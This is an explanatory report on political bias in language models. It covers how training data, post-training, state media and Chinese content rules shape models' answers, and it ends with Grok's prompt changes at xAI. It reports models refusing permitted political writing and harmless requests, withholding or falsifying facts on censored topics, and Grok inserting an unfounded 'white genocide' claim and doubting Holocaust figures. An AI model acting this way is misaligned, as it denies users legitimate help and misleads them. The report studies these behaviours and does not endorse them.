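*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that incoherent answers can hide a lean, so a base model can also score near the centre without being politically moderate. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever answer came first. The other three mostly gave the same answers in either order, so they weren't just guessing. But their answers were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions, and it is hard to tell whether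 that mix reflects the political content of the questions or incidental details of their wording.

The two sets of results are closer than they look. In Ceron and colleagues' test, the base models of OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 had no significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. A base model could easily have a faint lean that shows up over thousands of answers but not in a short survey, and later training could make it much stronger. The data explanation fits Bladon and Bent's results on geopolitical disputes less well, because Alibaba had trained Qwen's base model mainly on Chinese-language text and the model still didn't favour China.

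In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which stage of later training changes a model's opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular sets of fine-tuning examples and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The opinions changed early, and how they changed depended on the examples. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the share of answers that supported immigration by 15 points.

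Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed the models less, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better-rated and worse-rated answers in such datasets often take the same political position, so training on them does little to shift a model's position. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly disagreed, preference training did change the models' opinions. The effect of this stage depends on whether raters' choices divide along political lines. They could divide this way without any instruction from the company, for example if raters guess what their employer wants, as *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests.

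*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests how both explanations could be true. In controlled experiments, later training amplified imbalances of opinion already in the training text. If the same happens in commercial models, a small excess of left-leaning text could become a clear lean without anyone at the company intending it. The fine-tuning data may add to the effect, since OLMo 3's was far more lopsided than its pretraining data.

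The same experiments showed that preferences can pass from a "teacher" model to a "student" model that learns from its answers. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that models trained on WildChat similarly picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers and refusals. Two models from different companies can therefore resemble each other because one learned from the other's answers, or because both learned from a third model's.

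### Truthfulness and the lean to the left

Companies train models to be accurate as well as agreeable, and accuracy might itself push models to the left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during preference training. Three existing reward models all gave left-leaning statements higher scores, but they had learned from people's preferences, so the scores could simply reflect those people's politics.

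To remove those preferences, the researchers trained 12 reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia and used four sets of facts and falsehoods, which covered everyday knowledge, school science, claims from Wikipedia and questions that often draw false answers. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left.

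The researchers checked two possible explanations for the slant. The first was political content in the training facts, but it made up only about 2 percent of one set and less than 1 percent of the others, and they had removed what they found. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements share superficial features, such as more negative words. A very simple model that learned only from short sequences of words leaned left on one of the four sets, so style may explain the result there. The simple model showed no clear relationship to the results on the other three.

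The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the models lean left because the left is correct more often. A model that had learned to recognize the better-supported side should have leaned left most on climate change, where the scientific consensus is clearest. Instead, the lean was weaker there than on immigration or LGBTQ rights, and it was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about interests and values. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements.

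Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like plain facts. Pythia may also have learned during pretraining to associate factual writing with left-leaning positions. In that case, training for truthfulness would bring out a lean that came from the pretraining data, and neither stage alone would explain it.

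Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes the strongest version of the claim that good training produces a left-leaning model. Hagendorff gives two reasons. An honest model follows the best evidence, which on climate change and vaccines contradicts views that are more common on the right. Companies also train models to avoid harm, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of liberal morality, but not to honour authority, loyalty or the sacred, which many conservatives value more. Hagendorff concludes that people who want to remove the lean are arguing against safe and honest AI.

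The argument about honesty is partly right. A model that says human activity is warming the planet is accurate, and a good test wouldn't count that answer as slant. But few of the questions in political tests have a factual answer that experts agree on. Aldahoul and colleagues found that about half of the positions the 43 models they studied took on different issues were more liberal than the average Strong Democrat's. These positions were concentrated on healthcare, government spending, welfare and climate. Scientific consensus may explain the positions on climate, but it can't determine how much a government should spend on welfare.

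Expert consensus doesn't always favour the left. Most of the economists on the Clark Center's panel rejected the case for the Biden administration's rent cap, so a model that followed them would disagree with many Democrats. Researchers could test the consensus explanation by checking whether models side with experts on such questions too.

The argument about harm depends on what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion believe that it harms a child, and supporters of strict policing want to protect people from crime. A company could train a model to avoid those harms too. Hagendorff acknowledges that the usual training goals are not neutral, which weakens the claim of "inevitability", because the lean would follow only from one choice of values. Hagendorff also cites research that people on the left are on average more open to new ideas and more reflective. Even if they are, that doesn't show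 that any particular left-wing policy is correct.

The leading companies all train their models to be honest and harmless, yet Americans perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Honesty could still explain part of what the models have in common, but the differences must come from something else, such as the companies' fine-tuning examples and raters.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) lists skewed training text and expert consensus as possible causes of the lean. The two are hard to separate because academic writing is part of the training text. A model could learn a field's factual conclusions together with the political opinions of the people who work in it.

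### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues studied what they call "state-coordinated media" in China. This text is easier to trace from source to answer than left-leaning web text, which has no single author. An earlier project had identified 530,694 scripted articles that China's ruling party sent to newspapers to print. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the official ideas of President Xi Jinping.

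The researchers built their case from six studies and write that "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own". Each result has a possible innocent explanation, and they chose the studies so that one covers a weakness in another.

The first study searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with state-coordinated articles, using shared five-word sequences to find matches. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other parts of the web, so a company that removed official Chinese sites from its data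 would miss most of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose whether they use CulturaX or anything like it. In the second study, researchers looked for traces of the state's articles in the companies' models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they completed the rest almost exactly. Three OpenAI models and two Claude models did so for 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore very probably trained on this text. But a model can reproduce these phrases without its answers favoring the state's views.

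### What 6,400 documents did to a model

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining with one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained scripted news, the second contained unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and the third was a sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave every version the same English fine-tuning and asked it 144 political questions about China.

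After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. An unchanged model would score about 50 percent. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The difference between scripted and unscripted news shows that the effect doesn't come only from training on Chinese news about the same events.

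The researchers also compared answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model said it was, as did a version further trained on 64,000 documents from the general web. A version further trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and described China as a democratic country.

The 80 percent figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, even if only slightly, and doesn't measure how favourable the answers were. The experiment also probably exaggerates what 6,400 documents would do in a commercial model. Llama 2 had little other Chinese text in its training data to balance them, and the documents came last in its training, when text tends to have the most influence. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they can't know how closely their setup resembles the training of a commercial model.

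The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. If state media had the same effect on commercial models, those models should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues looked for this difference by asking GPT-3.5 questions about political leaders and institutions in both languages. They translated the answers so that the raters couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants picked the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked it about half the time, so the model wasn't simply more positive in Chinese.

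The same pattern appeared in four commercial models. A judge model rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 69 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got similar results. Using real questions reduced the risk that the researchers had picked ones that happened to produce a difference. Half of the requests about Chinese politics that the researchers examined were for help writing things like school essays, rather than for ChatGPT's opinion, so a slant could pass into the user's text.

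These differences may also arise because people who write in Chinese are warmer towards China than people who write in English, even when no official tells them what to write. The third study is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, since scripted news had a larger effect than general Chinese text. But general Chinese text had some effect too, and censorship has shaped that text by removing criticism. It is therefore unknown how much scripted articles alone contributed.

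Bladon and Bent got a less clear result with smaller models. Switching their imaginary disputes from English to Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China and two away from it, which could easily be chance. However, all seven base models moved towards China, mostly by small amounts. Base models haven't had the further training that chat models get, so this fits the idea that the difference between languages starts in the training text. The support is weak because one of the seven gave almost no usable answers and the Chinese versions imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. The disputes also didn't concern Chinese leaders or institutions, the subjects on which scripted articles are most common.

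### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media affects models through their training data, the effect should also appear outside China. In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that each have a dominant national language and are home to at least 70 percent of its speakers. Most text in such a language comes from one country, so that country's media should have an unusually large influence on what models learn from that text.

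The researchers asked two OpenAI and two Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more likely the models were to answer more favourably in the national language. The result held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. The pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same national languages, so those languages don't simply produce more favourable answers about every government.

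The comparison is still only a correlation across 37 countries, which differ in many ways besides press freedom. It also can't distinguish the effect of propaganda from the effect of censorship. A free press publishes a lot of criticism, and in the countries with the freest media the OpenAI models were, if anything, less favourable in the national language than in English. A government that suppressed criticism but published nothing itself might therefore produce the same pattern.

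Most of these tests date from 2023 to early 2025. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models and found broadly the same results. Together, the six studies are strong evidence that state media affects commercial models, although nobody outside the companies can remove the articles from the training data and measure the difference.

### Influence without regulation

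OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies whose models the Chinese government doesn't regulate, but it influenced those models by controlling much of what people publish in Chinese. Direct legal control appears to have a stronger effect. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the questions, in both languages.

Osmonbekov (2026), in a Fortune article about the research, points out that there is no evidence that Beijing set out to change American models, and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. China scripted news for human readers long before chatbots were popular. Now that governments know scripted news can also affect chatbots, some may publish more of it for that purpose. State outlets have an advantage over independent newspapers because they usually let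 anyone copy their articles, while independent newspapers often put theirs behind paywalls or sue AI companies for using them.

Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that few other countries use and that is rare in training data. Institutions other than governments can also meet these conditions. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules, they found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way, which is presumably good when the advice is sound.

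A government's speech laws can also affect models outside its territory. Osmonbekov reports on a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Testing from Australia, the Board asked ten models to write political criticism of ten governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers criticizing Donald Trump but none of the five criticizing Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, although those laws didn't apply to the person asking.

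The test doesn't show whether the refusals came from pretraining or from safety training that made the models too cautious about anything illegal. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so even if most developers train on text that repressive governments have shaped, their models don't all have to behave the same way.

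## Chinese models under China's content rules

Chinese state media reaches American models mainly through their training text. Chinese developers must also follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, rules the government issued in the summer of 2023 on what their models may produce. The clearest measurements of the rules' likely effect are in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2026.

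### What the rules require

Article 4 of the Measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues, which includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. The last ban is broad enough to cover accurate statements, such as an account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

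Before releasing a service that could sway public opinion or help people organize, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain the model to prevent more of it.

The CAC leaves most of the censoring to the companies and then checks their work, as it does with social media. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits in which CAC teams looked for high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by the blog Business Only Matters (2025), models are asked 2,000 questions before release and must refuse 95 percent of those on forbidden topics to pass. These figures are second-hand, but a test like this would give companies a reason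 to train their models to refuse.

Enforcement continues after release. During a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed the national filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 at the end of 2025. Applications that only call someone else's filed model go through a simpler registration with local regulators. The number registered rose from 435 to 955 over the same ten months. Many of these applications can use the same filed model, in which case its refusals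 affect the users of all of them.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, although they got fewer from Baidu's Ernie Bot. The table shows how often the models refused questions in Chinese.

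| Model | Year of test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Two Llama 2 and three GPT models (US) | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

An answer counted as a refusal only if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This count excluded long evasive answers, so the true gap may be larger. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

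Some of the answers the models gave were completely wrong. DeepSeek had the highest rate of such answers, about 22 percent, but the lowest rate among the Chinese models was 8.3 percent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent. BaiChuan was at the low end, perhaps because it had refused most of the questions it might have got wrong. The automatic accuracy check agreed with human judgement 83 percent of the time, so small differences mean little.

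The wrong answers took three forms. One model disputed the question, replying that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another described internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". A third falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. Fabrication of this kind is poor evidence of censorship by itself, because models also make things up when their training data contains little about a person.

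Refusals can extend to harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A company that risks a penalty only for blocking too little will presumably block too much.

### Regulation or training text

Censorship also removes text from the Chinese web, so a model could avoid a subject because its training data contained little about it, without any company intending this. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to separate this explanation from the effect of regulation.

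First, they repeated the questions in English. English training text is mostly outside the reach of Chinese censors, so refusals that come from censored text should largely disappear. All the models did refuse less in English, but the change within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This suggests that the Chinese companies deliberately made their models refuse. Censored training text could still contribute, though, because models carry some of what they learn in one language over to others. For example, when Waight and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese state media, its answers in other languages changed too.

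The second comparison used 30 less sensitive questions from the set of 145, on topics that a user can look up on Baidu, China's censored search engine. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank. Weaker technology or different customer tastes should have affected all the questions, so neither explains much of the gap. The comparison does less to rule out the training-text explanation, because censors remove text about the topics that the other 115 questions covered.

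Pan and Xu compared models from before and after the Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before that date, had by far the lowest refusal rate of the four. A single model is very weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

The study is observational, and Pan and Xu say it doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals. But regulation is very likely a large part of the cause, because the rules require companies to restrict this content, the regulator audits them for it, and the refusals are concentrated on the topics it suppresses.

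### Newer Chinese models

Seven of the nine models date from 2023. Chinese models have improved a lot since then, but newer ones still behave the same way in tests. In October 2026, CBS News reported that researchers had found Alibaba's Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*). People have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times, and companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it.

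China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) concludes that Alibaba has trained its Qwen3 models to give positive information about anything related to China, as well as to refuse questions. The state has long directed newspapers in a similar way, telling editors what to emphasize as well as what to leave out. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes two reports that have similar findings and also cover answers about the United States. A fluent, favourable answer doesn't alert the user that something is missing, as a refusal does.

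Asking in another language doesn't seem to change the models' answers much on the most sensitive subjects. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's chatbot with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin.

News Anarchist's *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights* (2026), a second-hand account of a technical study, reports that the base model of Qwen 3.5 accurately answered questions about Tiananmen and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, while the finished version deflected them with a stock phrase about being an AI assistant. If this is correct, the model learned the facts in pretraining, and later training taught it to withhold them. This fits Bladon and Bent's finding that an older Qwen moved towards China only after its later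 training.

Companies also censor outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that Chinese chatbot services also openly block content because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy the law. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot respond to some prompts by suggesting a new topic and then deleting the whole conversation. Someone who runs an open Chinese model on their own computer avoids this external censorship but still gets whatever training put into the model.

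That inner layer can survive further training by another company. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) looked at Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market. Some still followed the Chinese political line, even though China's rules don't govern what a Japanese company sells in Japan.

### Political figures in six languages

The studies so far covered subjects that the researchers already knew to be sensitive. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024, since published in npj Artificial Intelligence) covered a much broader range by having 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported.

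The first prompt was only "Tell me about Edward Snowden", with the name changed for each figure. In a new conversation, the same model then read the description and rated what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers had labelled each figure with the causes they supported or opposed, such as the European Union or free markets. The average rating for each label shows how favourably a model describes supporters or opponents of that cause.

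Models from Western countries were relatively warm towards advocates of equality, minority groups and human rights. Chinese models were particularly critical of China's critics, and Russian models were relatively favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union. The two Arabic-oriented models differed most from the rest, giving lower ratings to advocates of minority groups and human rights, but two models are too few to represent a region. The prompt's language had similar effects to the developer's region. For instance, prompts in Chinese produced warmer descriptions of China's supporters across all the models.

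The researchers found the largest contrasts between American models in English and Chinese models in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it shows how much the answers two typical users receive differ, but not how much each factor contributes.

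American companies' models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values. Google's Gemini was near the progressive end of the researchers' map, but a later Gemini was the most balanced model in the Washington Post's test. The two tests used different tasks as well as different versions of Gemini, and a model can describe campaigners for minority rights warmly and still give both sides of an argument about taxes.

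Because the questions were neutral and covered thousands of people, a few loaded prompts are unlikely to explain the result. The rating step is weaker because each model rated its own text. If a model rated a hostile description of a dissident as neutral, the ratings would miss some of its slant.

### The same issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the model's origin. They took 30 issues about China from American news outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese ones, and combined them with 100 realistic writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or a report outline. With three framings and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each of four models. A judge model labelled each response on a scale from "only pro" to "only con".

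Each figure in the table is the share of texts that were mostly or only in favour of the issue minus the share that were mostly or only against it, in percentage points.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
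| Qwen3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

In English, even the Chinese models wrote more negative than positive texts about the China issues. American journalists cover many of these issues critically, such as cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs, so a zero in the table doesn't mean neutrality towards China. The scores also measure approval of an issue, not of a country. For example, the US issues include cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text in favour of that raises a model's score.

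The comparisons across models and languages are more informative, because everything else stays the same. All four models were 17 to 43 points more favourable on the China issues when prompted in Chinese. On the US issues, the American models were more positive than the Chinese ones in both languages.

To compare the two effects, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of texts differ in their mix of stances:

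divergence = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p and q are the shares of a given stance in the two sets, m is the average of p and q, and Σ sums over all stances. Identical mixes have a divergence of 0. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.066, and changing the model's country of origin produced 0.056. Language mattered more on many China issues, especially Xi Jinping's governance and the response to COVID-19, while origin mattered more on most US issues.

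Pan and Xu seem to have found the reverse, since origin mattered far more than language in their study. But they measured refusals on subjects that the Chinese government suppresses. In the bilingual study, the Chinese models refused at most 5.3 percent of requests in any part of the table, so nearly all the differences came from what the models wrote. A likely explanation for both results is that developers train models to avoid a short list of forbidden topics in every language, while the tone of ordinary writing about China depends more on the training text in that language. With only two models from each country, the second half of that explanation is less certain than the first.

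### Left on American issues, official on Chinese ones

DeepSeek's model leaned left on the Washington Post's American questions. China's content rules require the company to protect the image of a one-party state, so it has a legal duty to intervene on Tiananmen or Xinjiang. But the rules have nothing to do with single-payer health care or the death penalty in Texas. On such subjects, a Chinese developer has little reason to change what its model learns from web text, other models' answers and raters, which are much the same sources that American developers use.

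On American political tests, sympathy for minorities and protesters usually counts as left-leaning, so a left-leaning score is different from support for the Chinese government. A model that defends the detention of Uyghurs takes a position that most of the American left rejects, even though China's ruling party calls itself communist.

Buyl and colleagues reduced their ratings to a map whose main axis ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 55 percent of the variation. Attitudes to China fell mostly on the second axis, which accounted for 11 percent. The method makes the axes uncorrelated across the models and languages in the study, so a position on the first does not predict a position on the second.

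DeepSeek does not favour authoritarian governments in general. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) asked models for yes-or-no opinions on whether leaders and institutions had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the authorities in 84 percent of its answers about China, 67 percent about Cambodia and 2 percent about Turkey. DeepSeek-V3 favoured them in all 60 of its answers about China.

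Each percentage is based on fewer than 61 answers. A habit of saying yes or no could explain the figure for Cambodia, but not the more extreme figures for China and Turkey. "Yes" is favourable on two of the three questions and unfavourable on the one about protest, so a model that always said yes would score about 67 percent, and one that always said no would score about 33. The Board ran the DeepSeek models on Google's cloud with the optional safety filters off, so DeepSeek's own chatbot service can't have produced the pattern.

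Researchers therefore need to specify the topic as well as the model when they report slant. Suppose a test has 20 questions on American social policy and 20 on Chinese sovereignty, and scores progressive answers −1 and nationalist ones +1. A model that gives progressive answers to the first group and nationalist answers to the second averages zero and looks moderate, although none of its answers are moderate.

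### American models and authoritarian leaders

In July and August 2026, several news outlets reported that American models, too, are lenient toward authoritarian governments. Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as responding like China's censored chatbots. Much of this coverage is based on two studies, the experiments by Waight and colleagues on Chinese state media and the Oversight Board's test, so the number of headlines does not show how much evidence there is. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, draws on both studies.

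The Board ran its test in English in March 2026. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked the models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about four targets in each place, five times each. The refusal rates of 34 and 14 percent that Osmonbekov reported are averages over all ten models, which behaved very differently from one another.

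| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

On this task, the developer's country doesn't predict a model's behavior well. An American model had the largest gap in the table, and two others refused about as often as DeepSeek's. Google's two models also behaved quite differently from each other, so knowing which company made a model isn't enough to predict its behavior either.

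The opinion questions gave almost the opposite result. When the models answered, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments than the freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write flyers against Xi, yet only 3 percent of its 31 opinions about Chinese authorities were favourable. DeepSeek's models were reluctant to write criticism of restrictive governments and also praised China's government. The headline comparison with China's censored chatbots fits some American models' refusals but not their opinions.

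Models were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57 percent of those answers, compared with 12 percent for the freer places. Safety training that steers models away from anything dangerous or illegal could produce such answers without any slant towards the government. However, the Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.

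The refusals about Taiwan are harder to explain by local danger or law, since people there can freely criticize their leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent of those about the other four free places. The older Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5 percent of those about the other four. The models may have learned from Chinese text that Taiwan's government is a sensitive subject, or later training may have made them cautious about territorial disputes. Repeating the test with other disputed places, such as Kosovo, would help distinguish these explanations.

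## Grok and its owner's interventions

Chinese companies tune their chatbots' political answers because the law requires it. The best-documented American case involves an owner, Elon Musk, rather than a law. Musk founded xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. People can use Grok in an app or by tagging it in a post on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Musk has often complained publicly about Grok's political answers, and xAI has changed Grok's instructions several times, sometimes within days of a complaint. In May 2025 xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can compare many of the changes with the answers that followed.

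### The stated aim of neutrality

Musk presented Grok as an alternative to ChatGPT, which he considered liberal. In April 2023 he accused OpenAI's programmers of "training the AI to lie" and promised an AI that would seek the truth even if that offended people. Grok became available to paying X users in December. Within two weeks conservatives were complaining that it answered much like ChatGPT, according to a Washington Post story that the Press Herald reprinted. Grok had written, for example, that vaccines don't cause autism and that trans women are women.

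Musk blamed the training data, replying that the internet is "overrun with woke nonsense". Rozado had given Grok some of the questionnaires he gave ChatGPT and got similar results, and he thought the two models had probably learned from similar web text. Musk objected that one of Rozado's charts exaggerated the lean, but promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Musk and X didn't respond when the Post asked what that action was.

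### Changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X saw that its displayed reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction was real. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it, that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI had removed it.

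Removing the instruction didn't bring back Grok's old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok still didn't name Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder infers that xAI may have used other controls, such as fine-tuning. A routine model update or different search results could also have had this effect.

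On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. The term refers to the unfounded claim, which Musk had repeatedly promoted, that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. Grok didn't always endorse the claim. In some replies it called the claim disputed and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it.

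xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes, blamed an unauthorized modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to monitor Grok around the clock.

The next day Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that people can manipulate numbers for political ends. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the same modification, which reportedly included an instruction to doubt mainstream narratives in general. The evidence for that wording is Grok's description of its prompt, and models can make up such descriptions. Still, the explanation is plausible, because such an instruction would apply to the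 Holocaust as much as to South Africa.

There is no direct evidence that Musk ordered either change. But if xAI's explanations are true, on two occasions a single employee was able to rewrite the political instructions of a chatbot on a major social network without anyone else checking.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was accurate. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he planned to have it rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge". He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek found many false claims in the replies, including one that COVID-19 vaccines had caused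 millions of unexplained deaths.

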